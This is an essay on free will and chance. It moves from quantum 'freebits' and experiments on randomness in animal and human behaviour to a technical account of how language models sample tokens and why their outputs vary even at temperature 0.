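Aaronson asks whether human choices could be unpredictable in the Knightian sense even to a predictor with unlimited technology. Ordinary bits could not make choices unpredictable in this way, because a predictor could read them without disturbing them. But according to the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can copy the unknown state of a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, and measuring that state reveals only a little of its information and destroys the rest.

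He therefore imagines "freebits", qubits that come from the early universe and whose probabilities nobody could ever work out. The faint microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang might carry some of them, but it dates from about 380,000 years later and presumably wouldn't reach a person deep in a mine. The brain would also have to amplify a freebit without leaving other traces that a predictor could read. If every qubit that reaches us turns out to have an ordinary, measurable source, the idea is false. Aaronson is sceptical of it and presents it as a model that scientists could refute.

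A program on an ordinary computer has no such protection. Anyone with access can copy it, restore an earlier state and run it again as often as they like. If it draws random numbers from a quantum device, they can't predict any of the draws, but they can calculate the probability of everything the program might do. Because those probabilities can be calculated, the program is as mechanistic as a decaying nucleus by Aaronson's standard.

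But a choice settled by a freebit would be no more up to the person making it, just as Alice gains no control over whether she lies if her lying has no probability. Aaronson largely accepts this. He calls unpredictability "freedom" and treats it as necessary but not sufficient for free will. He regards whether a choice is really the person's own as a question outside science.

A compatibilist will dispute even the claim that free will requires unpredictability, since a predictable choice, such as List's usual soft drink, can still be free. An incompatibilist will object instead that nobody today had any say over the early universe. Aaronson explores a reply that he credits to Carl Hoefer. The basic laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so perhaps present choices help fix facts about the early universe as much as those facts help fix present choices. This denies the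 consequence argument's premise that nobody has a choice about the distant past, which few people will give up easily.

### Robots with quantum processors

Neven, Read and Rees (2021) propose putting this kind of unpredictability into a machine in their paper *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?*, whose title alludes to Epicurus's swerving atoms. Hartmut Neven works on quantum computers at Google. The paper begins with a child who always picks vanilla ice cream. Her choice is predictable, but she acts on her preference. If a die picks the flavour, no one can predict it, but she has no choice, so the three agree that probability alone does not amount to agency.

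They propose that forces in physics may be the effects of preferences, with strong preferences producing predictable behaviour and weak ones producing chance. They then argue that a system of about 100 qubits is too complicated for anyone to predict, even in terms of probabilities. It has 2<sup>100</sup> possible outcomes, about 10<sup>30</sup>, so no experimenter could repeat the run enough times to measure how often each one occurs. In their view, nobody can then rule out that agency selected the outcome.

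Aaronson had a different kind of unpredictability in mind. Quantum theory gives each of those outcomes a definite probability, and the obstacle is the work of calculating or measuring them all. The output of a good pseudo-random generator is also impractical to predict. The engineers who designed the circuit know how to prepare its state, so they can make it again. The no-cloning theorem rules out copying only when nobody knows how the state was prepared. Nor is the inability to exclude agency evidence for it, as Neven and colleagues partly concede when they write that none of this proves agency exists.

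Their robot would have three parts. A quantum circuit would prepare a state that they suggest the robot might experience as pleasant. A feedback loop, based on error correction in quantum computers, would protect that state and translate readings of it into English words for feelings. A neural network would be connected to the loop so that the network's mistakes threatened the pleasant state. Neven and colleagues conjecture that a machine with such a state to protect would learn better.

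The feedback loop is the part that would give such a robot something like a goal. Engineers could build a similar loop around an ordinary chip and test whether it improves learning without quantum hardware.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that a purely quantum machine would be poorly suited to being an agent. An agent must store information about its surroundings and compare it with its plans, but the no-cloning theorem prevents a purely quantum system from copying unknown states. Decoherence solves this problem by settling large objects into stable states that many things can record. Decoherence, which Tegmark used to argue against the quantum brain, therefore helps make planning possible.

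### A language model with a quantum source

A simpler proposal is to change only the source of a machine's random numbers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word piece, then usually uses a random number to pick one. If "yes" has a probability of 60 per cent and "no" has 40, a random number between 0 and 1 gives "yes" when it is below 0.6. The number normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, but a quantum device could supply it instead. The model would calculate the same probabilities and pick in the same way.

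The operator would, however, lose the ability to repeat a run. *Quantum Technology for Economists* (2020) counts this as a disadvantage for research, since nobody can regenerate physical random numbers from a seed. For security it can be an advantage. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes an attack on image generators in which somebody tampers with the software that supplies the random numbers. The defence, which would also apply to language models, is to use a quantum source, whose numbers the attacker cannot predict or reproduce.

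No experiment published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have run one language model with both pseudorandom and quantum random numbers and compared the answers. *On the Effects of Pseudo and Quantum Random Number Generators* (2019) compared them in neural networks and random forests, simpler programs that classify data. Those tests used the random numbers to build the models, not to choose words in an answer.

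A good experiment with a language model would need roughly 39,000 answers from each source of randomness to detect a difference of one percentage point on questions that the model gets right half the time. Researchers should expect to find no difference, because a generator that passes every feasible test would pass this one too. If they did find one, the most likely explanation would be a faulty generator or a programming mistake.

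The change that matters to an incompatibilist would not show in the model's answers, and it would depend on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. If a measurement has one result and nothing fixes it beforehand, the model's next word is undetermined until the device makes the measurement. In Bohm's theory, the starting positions of the particles already fix the word. In many-worlds, the model writes "yes" in some branches and "no" in others, so there is no single answer that it chose.

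## Experiments on random behaviour in animals and people

Biologists cannot tell from an animal's behaviour what kind of chance lies behind it, just as a reader cannot tell from a language model's answers whether a quantum event or a hidden seed picked each word. But they can test whether variability in the nervous system is useful to the animal. If it is, the animal should do worse without it and should vary its behaviour more in some situations than in others. If the variability is only interference, like static on a radio, the animal should do better without it.

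### Flies in an empty arena

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues glued fruit flies to copper hooks and recorded how hard each one tried to turn as it flew on the spot inside a drum for 30 minutes. For 13 of the flies, the drum was plain white and nothing a fly did changed what it saw. These flies kept making sudden turns, although there was nothing to turn towards or away from. Two comparison groups of 13 flies could steer their drums, one with a single stripe and the other with an even pattern.

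If the turns were simple noise, like the clicks of a Geiger counter, a fly would be equally likely to turn at every moment. The flies left too many long gaps between turns for that. Maye and colleagues then simulated noise whose average rate also wandered at random, which reproduced the long gaps but not their order. Shuffling the flies' gaps significantly changed a measure of their structure, but shuffling the simulated gaps did not, so when a fly turned depended partly on when it had turned before. Finally, they fitted equations to part of each record and used them to forecast the rest. Nonlinear equations, in which tiny differences can grow as they do for the ball on the billiard table, gave better forecasts than linear ones.

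Maye and colleagues concluded that the turns come from noise combined with an unstable process inside the brain, which may well be deterministic. However, their simulated fly could either turn like a real one or show the same nonlinear pattern, but not both at once. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* (2023) reanalysed the flies' turns with a different mathematical method and also found little randomness in them.

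### Brembs's biological free will

Björn Brembs, who worked on the fly experiment, used it to argue that free will is a biological trait that animals have in different amounts. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) begins with the danger of being predictable. The tentacled snake disturbs the water on one side of a fish, which automatically darts away from the sudden change in pressure and into the snake's mouth. Cockroaches are harder to catch this way because they run from a puff of air at an angle that nobody can predict exactly.

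Variation also helps animals to learn. Experimenters can train a tethered fly by heating it with a beam whenever it turns left. At first it turns left and right equally often. The fly has no cue that its turning controls the heat, so it can find out only by trying different turns. It then turns left less often. Variation may help flies in free flight too. *Free-Flight Odor Tracking in Drosophila* (2007) reports that the distances they fly between turns have no typical length, which suits a search for scattered food.

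Brembs thinks freedom requires more than chance. He favours a two-stage model, in which a partly random process produces options and the animal's reasons and motives select among them. But he also claims to have shown that we would not exist if our brains could not choose differently given identical circumstances *and history*. The experiments do not show this. In one that he describes, the geneticist Seymour Benzer put flies at one end of a tube with a light at the other. Some ran to the light and some did not. When Benzer tested the two groups again separately, the same percentage of each group ran to the light. So the flies were not of two fixed types. But only the surroundings were the same in both tests, and a fly's brain could have been in a different state the second time.

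His evolutionary argument has a similar gap. Natural selection favours animals that their predators cannot predict, but a pseudo-random process would make an animal as unpredictable to them as an undetermined one. The white drum experiment also tests only the first half of his two-stage model. No turn did the fly any good there, so the experiment could not show whether flies select turns that suit their goals. The heat experiment is better evidence that they do.

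### Songbirds that need noise to practise

Young zebra finches learn to sing by imitating an adult. At first their song varies widely from one attempt to the next, and over several weeks it settles into a close copy. Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, tested whether LMAN, a small forebrain region, produces this variation. They recorded the birds before and after injecting LMAN on both sides of the brain with a drug that silences neurons.

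The birds began to sing again within about an hour, and their song had become much more regular. The average score for how much a syllable varies between attempts fell from 0.46 to about 0.26 across 25 syllables from six birds, and every syllable became less variable. The young birds were now more consistent than adults singing to themselves. By the next day their song was as variable as before. A second drug that silences neurons in another way had a similar effect, while injections into a neighbouring region made no significant difference.

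Each of 17 recorded LMAN neurons that connect to the song-producing pathway fired differently every time the bird sang the same phrase. The correlation between a neuron's firing on two attempts averaged only 0.05, compared with 0.90 for neurons that control song in adults. Still, the firing of 13 of the 17 neurons was partly related to the song. Ölveczky and colleagues suggest that LMAN might push the variation towards the song the bird is trying to learn.

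When earlier researchers permanently destroyed LMAN in young birds, the birds' song stopped changing too soon and remained poor. The noise therefore seems to help the bird, which needs to try different versions to find out which sound right. Birds can also reduce this noise, as when an adult male sings to a female. His song is most consistent then, and the firing of his LMAN neurons varies less than when he sings alone. *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit* (2018) cites evidence that more activity in LMAN makes the song more variable and less activity makes it less variable.

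### Rats that stop using experience

In matching pennies, a player who cannot out-think an opponent does best by choosing at random. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) tested whether rats do this. A rat chose between a left and a right port while a computer searched the rat's earlier choices for patterns and predicted the next one. The rat could get a reward only if the prediction was wrong, so choosing at random would earn a reward on half the trials.

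Against the weakest of three computer opponents, the rats earned rewards on about 42 per cent of trials in their first session, and some later reached 60 per cent. Random choice could not explain a rate that high, so those rats had learned to predict the computer. The strongest opponent used a machine-learning method that could find much subtler patterns. Against it, the rats' choices showed the least structure, and the rats earned rewards on about 48 per cent of trials.

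To find out whether these rats were still paying attention to their results, Tervo and colleagues secretly changed the game so that the sequence left, left, right always earned a reward. A rat choosing at random would be rewarded on about 16 per cent of trials, and a rat that kept repeating the sequence on 33 per cent. Rats that had played the middle opponent reached about 24 per cent by the third session. Rats that had played the strongest opponent averaged only 14.5 per cent, although in the first session they had hit on the sequence and been rewarded for it about as often as the others.

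The difference depended on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals use what they have learned about a situation. When Tervo and colleagues silenced it, rats could no longer follow the hidden sequence, but rats playing the strongest opponent did as well as before. Against the middle opponent, silencing the region raised the rats' reward rate from 44.5 to 47.6 per cent, because they became harder to predict.

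Noradrenaline, a chemical that a small cluster of brainstem cells releases into this region, appears to switch rats between the two ways of choosing. Tervo and colleagues gave those cells artificial receptors so that a drug could raise or lower the release. Raising it in five rats that had played the middle opponent kept them from finding the hidden sequence (12.7 per cent in the third session). Lowering it in five rats that had played the strongest opponent let them find the sequence (22.2 per cent).

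So a rat's brain can make its choices more random when prediction fails, much as the warehouse guard leaves each night's choice to chance but still controls the odds. But the rats' control was crude. Those that had faced the strongest opponent kept choosing almost at random for three sessions after a simple pattern had become the better strategy.

In another experiment on rodents, chance entered late in the decision. Murakami, Shteingart and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct Sources of Deterministic and Stochastic Components of Action Timing Decisions*, recorded from two frontal areas while rats decided how long to wait. Neurons in both areas reflected predictable influences on the waiting time, but only those in the area more directly involved in movement reflected the unpredictable variation between trials. Two-stage models propose the reverse order, with chance coming first. However, the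 experiment concerned only when the rats acted, and chance might enter at a different stage when an animal considers what to do.

### People trying to be random

People are poor at producing random sequences on request. When asked to write down 100 imaginary coin tosses, they usually switch between heads and tails too often. About 80 per cent of real sequences of 100 tosses contain a run of at least six heads or six tails, but people seldom write one. In the 1960s the British psychologist Alan Baddeley asked people to call out letters at random and found that the faster they had to go, the more they relied on familiar letter pairs and alphabetical order.

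People can learn to produce more random sequences. In 1986 the American psychologist Allen Neuringer had people type sequences using only two digits and told them after each one how it scored on statistical tests. After a lot of practice, their sequences passed ten tests that their early ones had failed. The experiment shows that behaving unpredictably is partly a skill. It doesn't show whether the typists' choices were undetermined, because a deterministic pseudo-random generator can pass such tests too.

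People sometimes choose more randomly in competition without being asked to. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* (2019) reports that players of a fox-and-rabbit game chose more randomly after a loss. The more a player did this, the less successful they were against both simulated and human opponents. Random choice is a safe way to play against someone who can predict you, but it makes no use of what you have learned about an opponent you could have beaten.

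### Brain activity before a spontaneous movement

In the 1980s the American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it and to note the time on a fast-moving clock when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of voltage before such movements, which began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many people concluded that the brain decides before the person does and that free will is an illusion, but Libet thought people could still consciously veto a movement (*Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, 2025).

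Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offer a different explanation of the build-up. They model the decision to move as a quantity that accumulates, leaks away and fluctuates at random. Telling a person to move at some unspecified time raises this quantity close to a threshold, and the person moves when a random fluctuation eventually carries it over.

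If a movement starts when fluctuating brain activity crosses a threshold, recordings will show a build-up on average even if nothing in the brain is preparing that particular movement. Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. Activity must have been rising just before it crossed the threshold, and the average leaves out the times when it rose and fell back. Similarly, if someone collected share-price charts that all end on the day the price first passed 100, the average chart would climb towards the end even if no trader had planned the rise.

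Sixteen people repeated Libet's task. Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to fit how long people waited before moving, and the same settings closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential in the 14 people who showed one (r² = 0.96). In a second task, a click sometimes told people to press the button immediately. If the level fluctuates all the time, people should react fastest when the click comes while the level is near the threshold. Their fastest reactions did follow a build-up of voltage that had started well before the unpredictable click. Schurger and colleagues say this shows only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations.

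Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, gave this model a more realistic kind of noise, which drifts slowly as brain activity does, and confirmed two new predictions. But Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that brain recordings became more alike from one trial to the next as a self-initiated action approached. The model could reproduce this only if its noise decreased before the action, which looks more like preparation than waiting for a random fluctuation.

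The follow-ups from 2025 are also divided. *Probing for intentions* found that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect people's awareness that they are preparing to move, which fits the noise model. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) had 36 people press buttons at their own pace and varied how well they could predict what a press would cause. The readiness potential depended on the outcome people expected. Noise alone cannot explain that, although expectations might affect how close the level starts to the threshold.

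If Schurger's model is right, the brain does not decide until its activity crosses the threshold, so Libet's result does not show an unconscious decision half a second earlier. Nor does the model show that people choose the moment freely, since a random fluctuation determines it. But the exact moment matters little. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that Libet's volunteers had consciously decided to move before any readiness potential began. The noise affects only when they move, just as the radium in Dennett's device affects only whether people answer with a finger or a foot.

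Chance may also influence whether people act at all. According to *There Is No Free Won't* (2013), when people were free to act or hold back, their brain activity beforehand predicted whether they would hold back, and random background fluctuations may be part of the cause. This challenges Libet's idea of a conscious veto that is independent of such activity.

### Choices that matter

Nobody deserves praise or blame for when they move a finger, so Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared trivial choices with serious ones. Eighteen people first rated charitable causes. They then saw the names of two charities at a time and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks, they pressed the key for the charity they wanted to receive $1,000. In others, both charities would get $500 whichever key they pressed.

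People took 2.3 seconds on average over the serious choices and 1.0 second over the trivial ones. Their serious choices matched their earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time and their trivial choices 52 per cent, which is close to chance. A clear readiness potential came before the trivial choices but not before the serious ones. Its slope was significant in 14 of the 18 people for trivial choices and in 5 for serious ones. A later signal linked to preparing one hand rather than the other was the same in both conditions, so the movement did not explain the difference in readiness potential.

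Maoz and colleagues extended Schurger's model to explain this. Two accumulators race towards a threshold, one for each charity. Each has a steady push and some noise, and the gap between the two pushes is wider when the person's preference matters. One pair of accumulators, in the area that produces the readiness potential, settles trivial choices, while a separate pair elsewhere settles serious ones. These are the values that best fitted people's behaviour:

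| Choice | Push towards higher-rated charity | Push towards the other | Noise | Chose higher-rated charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, ratings far apart | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 99% |
| Serious, ratings close | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 83% |
| Trivial, ratings far apart | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 54% |
| Trivial, ratings close | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 49% |

When the pushes towards each option are nearly equal, noise decides between them. Noise is also present in serious choices, but it matters less as the reasons for one charity get stronger, and when they are strong it can seldom reverse the result. The values in the table were chosen to fit the behaviour, so they are not independent evidence for the model. The fitted model also predicted a readiness potential before trivial choices and almost none before serious ones, and the recordings matched this, which is a better test.

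The experiment was small and provides moderate evidence that the readiness potential was entirely absent from serious choices. In one analysis, the data were about three times as likely if it was absent as if it was present. Maoz and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been present but much weaker. They did not test whether consciousness plays a larger part in serious choices, so the experiment provides no evidence that it does.

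The serious choices between charities with similar ratings come closest to what Balaguer calls torn decisions. These choices also showed no clear readiness potential, and people still chose the charity they had rated higher 83 per cent of the time. So reasons usually settled even the hard serious choices. Someone who places free will in torn decisions needs cases that reasons don't settle, and noise has the most influence in those cases.

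### Whether the noise is quantum

None of these experiments can show whether the randomness comes from quantum chance or from the ordinary complicated workings of a brain. Brembs says that nobody knows whether the tiny disturbances that a fly's brain amplifies are quantum events or the effects of heat. Ölveczky and colleagues list several possible sources for the variation in birdsong, including the random release of chemicals between neurons and the complex activity of a whole network, which could be deterministic. Tervo and colleagues state that no experiment can prove that a rat's choices are truly random. Tegmark's calculation about decoherence does not settle the question either.

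A direct test would require putting the same brain into exactly the same state twice to see whether it did the same thing. Nobody can do this with a fly or a person. The simulations do not help, since Schurger's model reproduced the readiness potential with random numbers from an ordinary computer, which generates them deterministically. Varied behaviour may not require random numbers at all. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* (2013) describes robots whose controller is purely deterministic. They explore in varied ways, and an observer could not tell where the variation comes from.

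## How chance enters a language model's output

Engineers can put a language model into exactly the same state twice, which nobody can do with a fly's brain. They can also identify the step at which random numbers normally enter, and remove it or repeat it exactly.

### From scores to a word

Language models write one token at a time, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of words and word pieces. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a single step of this process. The model first turns the text so far, including the user's request and its own output, into a long list of numbers. It also stores a list of the same length for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and adds a constant for that token. The better a token fits the text, the higher its score. The model uses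 no random numbers up to this point.

A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / [exp(z<sub>1</sub>/T) + exp(z<sub>2</sub>/T) + …]

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the score of token *i*, T is the temperature, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the text so far is "The van took the back" and only three tokens are in the running: "road" with a score of 2, "lane" with 1 and "path" with 0. At temperature 1 the three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "road" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 67 per cent. Other temperatures give other probabilities from the same scores:

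| Temperature | "road" (score 2) | "lane" (score 1) | "path" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A low temperature stretches the gaps between the scores and a high one shrinks them, but neither changes the order of the tokens.

Chance, or something that looks like it, enters only at this step. A pseudo-random generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and the software gives each token a share of that interval equal to its probability. At temperature 1, "road" covers 0 to 0.665, "lane" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "path" covers the rest. If the number is 0.85, the next word is "lane". The same number gives "road" at temperature 0.5 and "path" at temperature 2.

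Many services drop the unlikely tokens before the draw. One common rule keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90 per cent. At temperature 1, "road" and "lane" together reach 91 per cent, so "path" drops out and the probabilities of the other two rise to 73 and 27 per cent. At temperature 0, the formula would require dividing by zero, so programmers make the software take the token with the highest score instead of drawing one, which is called greedy decoding.

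The software then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the step, so one different word changes the scores for everything after it. In a chatbot the result may only be a different phrase, but Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent whose first few tokens determine whether it looks up an order or passes the complaint to a person. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> different passages of 20 tokens.

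### Running a model again from its seed

The weights (the numbers fixed by training), the input, the seed and the arithmetic together determine a language model's output. Hydari and Iqbal show this by imagining two copies of a model that start from the same text and so compute the same scores and probabilities. Their random number generators are in the same state, so they produce the same number, which picks the same token. Each copy adds that token to its text and each generator moves on by one step, so the copies are again in identical states, and the argument repeats for every later token. Readers can try this with code that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and has each write 40 tokens at temperature 0.8 from the same seed.

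LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how to make random sampling repeatable on a busy server. Each request carries its own seed, and a fixed rule turns the seed into a noise value for every token. The software adds the noise to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. With Gumbel noise, each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. For example, if "road", "lane" and "path" have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and noise values of −0.48, 1.50 and 0.37, their totals are 1.52, 2.50 and 0.37, so the next word is "lane". Repeating the request with the same seed produces the same noise and therefore the same word.

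An operator can replay a model's choice of word as van Inwagen imagined God replaying Alice's choice. If the operator restores everything, including the seed, the model writes "lane" in all 1,000 replays. If the operator supplies a new seed each time, the model writes "road" in about 665 replays, "lane" in 245 and "path" in 90. This variety comes from the operator changing the seed between replays.

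Exact repetition is harder outside the laboratory. Companies that let customers set a seed may promise only to try to reproduce the same output, because the equipment that runs the service can change. An agent that reads a web page may also produce different output with the same seed, because the page can change between runs.

### Why answers vary at temperature 0

A model at temperature 0 makes no random draw, so it should give the same answer every time it gets the same question. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 continued with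 "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

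That explains why totals can differ, but not why the order of addition changes from one request to the next. A graphics chip runs thousands of calculations side by side, and they may finish in an unpredictable order, but the operations a language model needs to produce text do not depend on which calculation finishes first. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, every result was identical to the last bit. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable finishing order for the changes between requests.

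The order in which a model adds numbers depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different scores, so two tokens with almost equal scores can change places in the ranking. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same.

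Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) later measured these effects in more detail in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. They used both 16-bit arithmetic, which is standard because it saves memory, and 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits. The least stable model was one that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on a 2024 school mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups in 16-bit arithmetic and zero in 32-bit. The length of its answers to a single question typically varied by about 9,000 tokens.

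Yuan and colleagues also examined where two answers to the same question diverged. In one case, the two most likely next words were "know" and "have". One set-up gave them probabilities of 49.75 and 43.91 per cent, and another gave 46.64 and 46.65 per cent, so greedy decoding chose "know" in the first and "have" in the second.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, explain why rounding matters only when the leading tokens have nearly equal probabilities, as in this case. They ran the same prompts 50 times alongside other requests and found that the scores varied by about the same amount everywhere, but that probabilities changed noticeably only when they lay between roughly 10 and 90 per cent. This follows from the shape of the softmax formula. If two tokens have equal scores and one gains 0.04, its probability rises from 50 to 51 per cent. For a token already at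 99 per cent, the same gain raises it only to 99.04. The variation in scores grew with batch size but was much the same for models of very different sizes and for chips from two manufacturers.

This variation is hardly the model's own choice. Nothing in the request, the weights or anything we might call the model's goals explains why eight texts had "New York City" and the other 992 did not. The difference came from how many other people were using the server at the time. We would not say that a witness had exercised free will if her testimony depended on how many people were in the building next door.

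A model's output can vary even without traffic from other users. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports such variation in tests that ran requests one at a time. Servers often keep the results of processing the start of a text and reuse them when the same text comes up again. Reuse changes how many tokens the chip handles at once, which changes the rounding, so an answer can depend on whether the server has seen the opening of the request before. The model doesn't choose this variation, just as it doesn't choose the variation caused by traffic.

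Providers could remove most of this variation, but their servers would run more slowly. LMSYS sent prompts through its server software 50 times and got up to 18 different outputs per prompt in the normal mode and one in the deterministic mode, which was about 34 per cent slower on average. In tests reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer also slowed the ten other requests in its batch, and the server's throughput fell by 56 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps the shape of each calculation the same whatever other requests arrive, which was 15 to 324 per cent faster than rewriting the arithmetic.

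Some people want a model's answers to vary. The subtitle of *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls variability the "heartbeat" of artificial cognition. Raising the temperature and using a new seed each time varies the answers in known proportions and still allows an exact replay, whereas rounding errors vary them in unknown proportions and don't allow an exact replay.

### Could the model have answered otherwise?

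Suppose a chatbot is asked for its favourite colour and says "blue". Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, points out that what it would have said if asked about food instead depends on what we take the model to be. On a literal reading, the model includes the random number generator and its seed, and it is deterministic. On an idealised reading, each token is a truly random draw from the model's probabilities, and the model excludes the details of how a computer imitates such a draw.

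The two readings can disagree. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer yes or no to "Is it a good day for a drive?" and to "Is it a good day for a walk?" The software chooses the answer using a random number between 0 and 1. One version answers "yes" to either question if the number is below 0.5. Another uses the same rule for the drive, but answers "yes" about the walk if the number is 0.5 or above. If the number is 0.3 and the question is about the drive, both versions answer "yes". Had the question been about the walk, the first version would certainly have answered "yes" and the second "no". Yet both say "yes" to each question half the time, so no user could tell them apart. On the idealised reading, the chance of a "yes" about the walk would have been 50 per cent for either version.

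Some researchers use a method that falls between the two. They reuse the noise behind the actual answer with the altered question, which favours answers close to the original. If a model picked 1 from a thousand equally likely numbers, the method implies that it would also have picked 1 under any other prompt that left all the numbers equally likely. Beckers thinks this closeness is useful for some purposes but should not be part of the meaning of "would have".

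Beckers prefers the idealised reading. He imagines a model whose seed comes from the clock. On the literal reading, the answer it would have given to a different prompt depends on whether it was asked on Tuesday or Wednesday, although the day has nothing to do with either prompt. He adds that computer scientists usually adopt the idealised reading too, ignoring the generator when they describe programs that use random numbers.

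The dispute about free will is about whether the model could have given a different answer to the *same* question, which neither reading was designed to address. On the literal reading, it could have done so only if the seed or the arithmetic had been different. On the idealised reading, other answers had some probability before the draw, so one of them might have come up. But after the draw, Beckers's idealised theory still returns the actual answer if the prompt stays the same, because in that theory causes that produced an effect in the actual world produce the same effect in any imagined one.

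His argument supports the idealised reading as a useful description, but it doesn't show that the machine has more than one possible future. Like List's description of Ann, the idealised reading omits the detail that settles the outcome. A compatibilist can still use it to interpret "the model could have answered no" as meaning that the model gives "no" a fair probability in that situation, which is the kind of ability that Taylor and Dennett looked for in a chess program. An incompatibilist who insists on holding everything fixed needs the literal reading, on which the model could not have answered otherwise unless its random numbers came from an undetermined physical source.

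### Is determinism a reason to deny that models have minds?

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published conversations with the company's language model LaMDA and suggested that it might be sentient. Shardlow and Przybyła (2022) replied in *Deanthropomorphising NLP* that no such model can be conscious. They argue partly that language models are deterministic, because anyone with the same data, method and starting conditions could recreate the training exactly. Even the random numbers used in training come from a generator. They know of no case in which consciousness arose from such a controllable process, and they cite work on the brain that links consciousness to random variation. They also note that LaMDA passed sums to a calculator, which always gives the same result for the same sum.

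It is roughly true that language models are deterministic, but repeating a training run exactly takes care. LMSYS had to switch several parts of its software to deterministic settings before two runs matched. It is harder to say whether a deterministic system could have a mind. All known conscious beings have noisy brains, but this is weak evidence that a mind needs noise, because they are also all animals made of cells, and nobody can tell from these cases which shared features matter. It is also unknown whether the noise in brains is undetermined, so brains may be as deterministic as LaMDA.

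If determinism were what kept a language model from having a mind, engineers could remove the obstacle by replacing its pseudorandom number generator with a quantum device. The model's typical answers would stay the same, and it is hard to believe that the swap would give it a mind.

Shardlow and Przybyła anticipate the objection that people use calculators too. They answer that a sentient being may choose "non-deterministically" whether to use one and how far to trust it. But it seems more important that the choice depends on something sensible, such as how hard the sum is or whether the last result looked wrong, and a deterministic program can base its choice on these.

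Their main argument is better and does not depend on determinism. It relies on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. In a language model, information flows in one direction within each step, and each step passes only a single word to the next. The theory implies that such a system is not conscious, even if engineers add a quantum device. Their point that a trained model no longer learns does not depend on determinism either, since engineers could let it keep learning without adding any chance.

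People have also used chance as a reason to deny that machines think, as Jefferson did in his remark about machine-written sonnets. If a language model samples from a seeded generator, critics can object both that its words are random and that they are fixed in advance. Neither objection is about the scoring, the part of the process that makes one text better than another.

### What determined machines have achieved

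Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, and today's programs easily beat every human champion. A program that searches to a fixed depth on one processor will play the same move whenever it starts from the same state. If the search runs on several processors, small differences in timing can change the move, much as batch sizes can change a language model's words. But the program's strength comes from how it searches and judges positions.

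Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence requires success in a wide range of environments, so someone who accepts it could deny that chess programs, which only play chess, are very intelligent. This objection is weaker against language models, because one model can write software, translate and discuss a legal contract. In November 2026 a language model also helped to settle the most famous open problem in mathematics.

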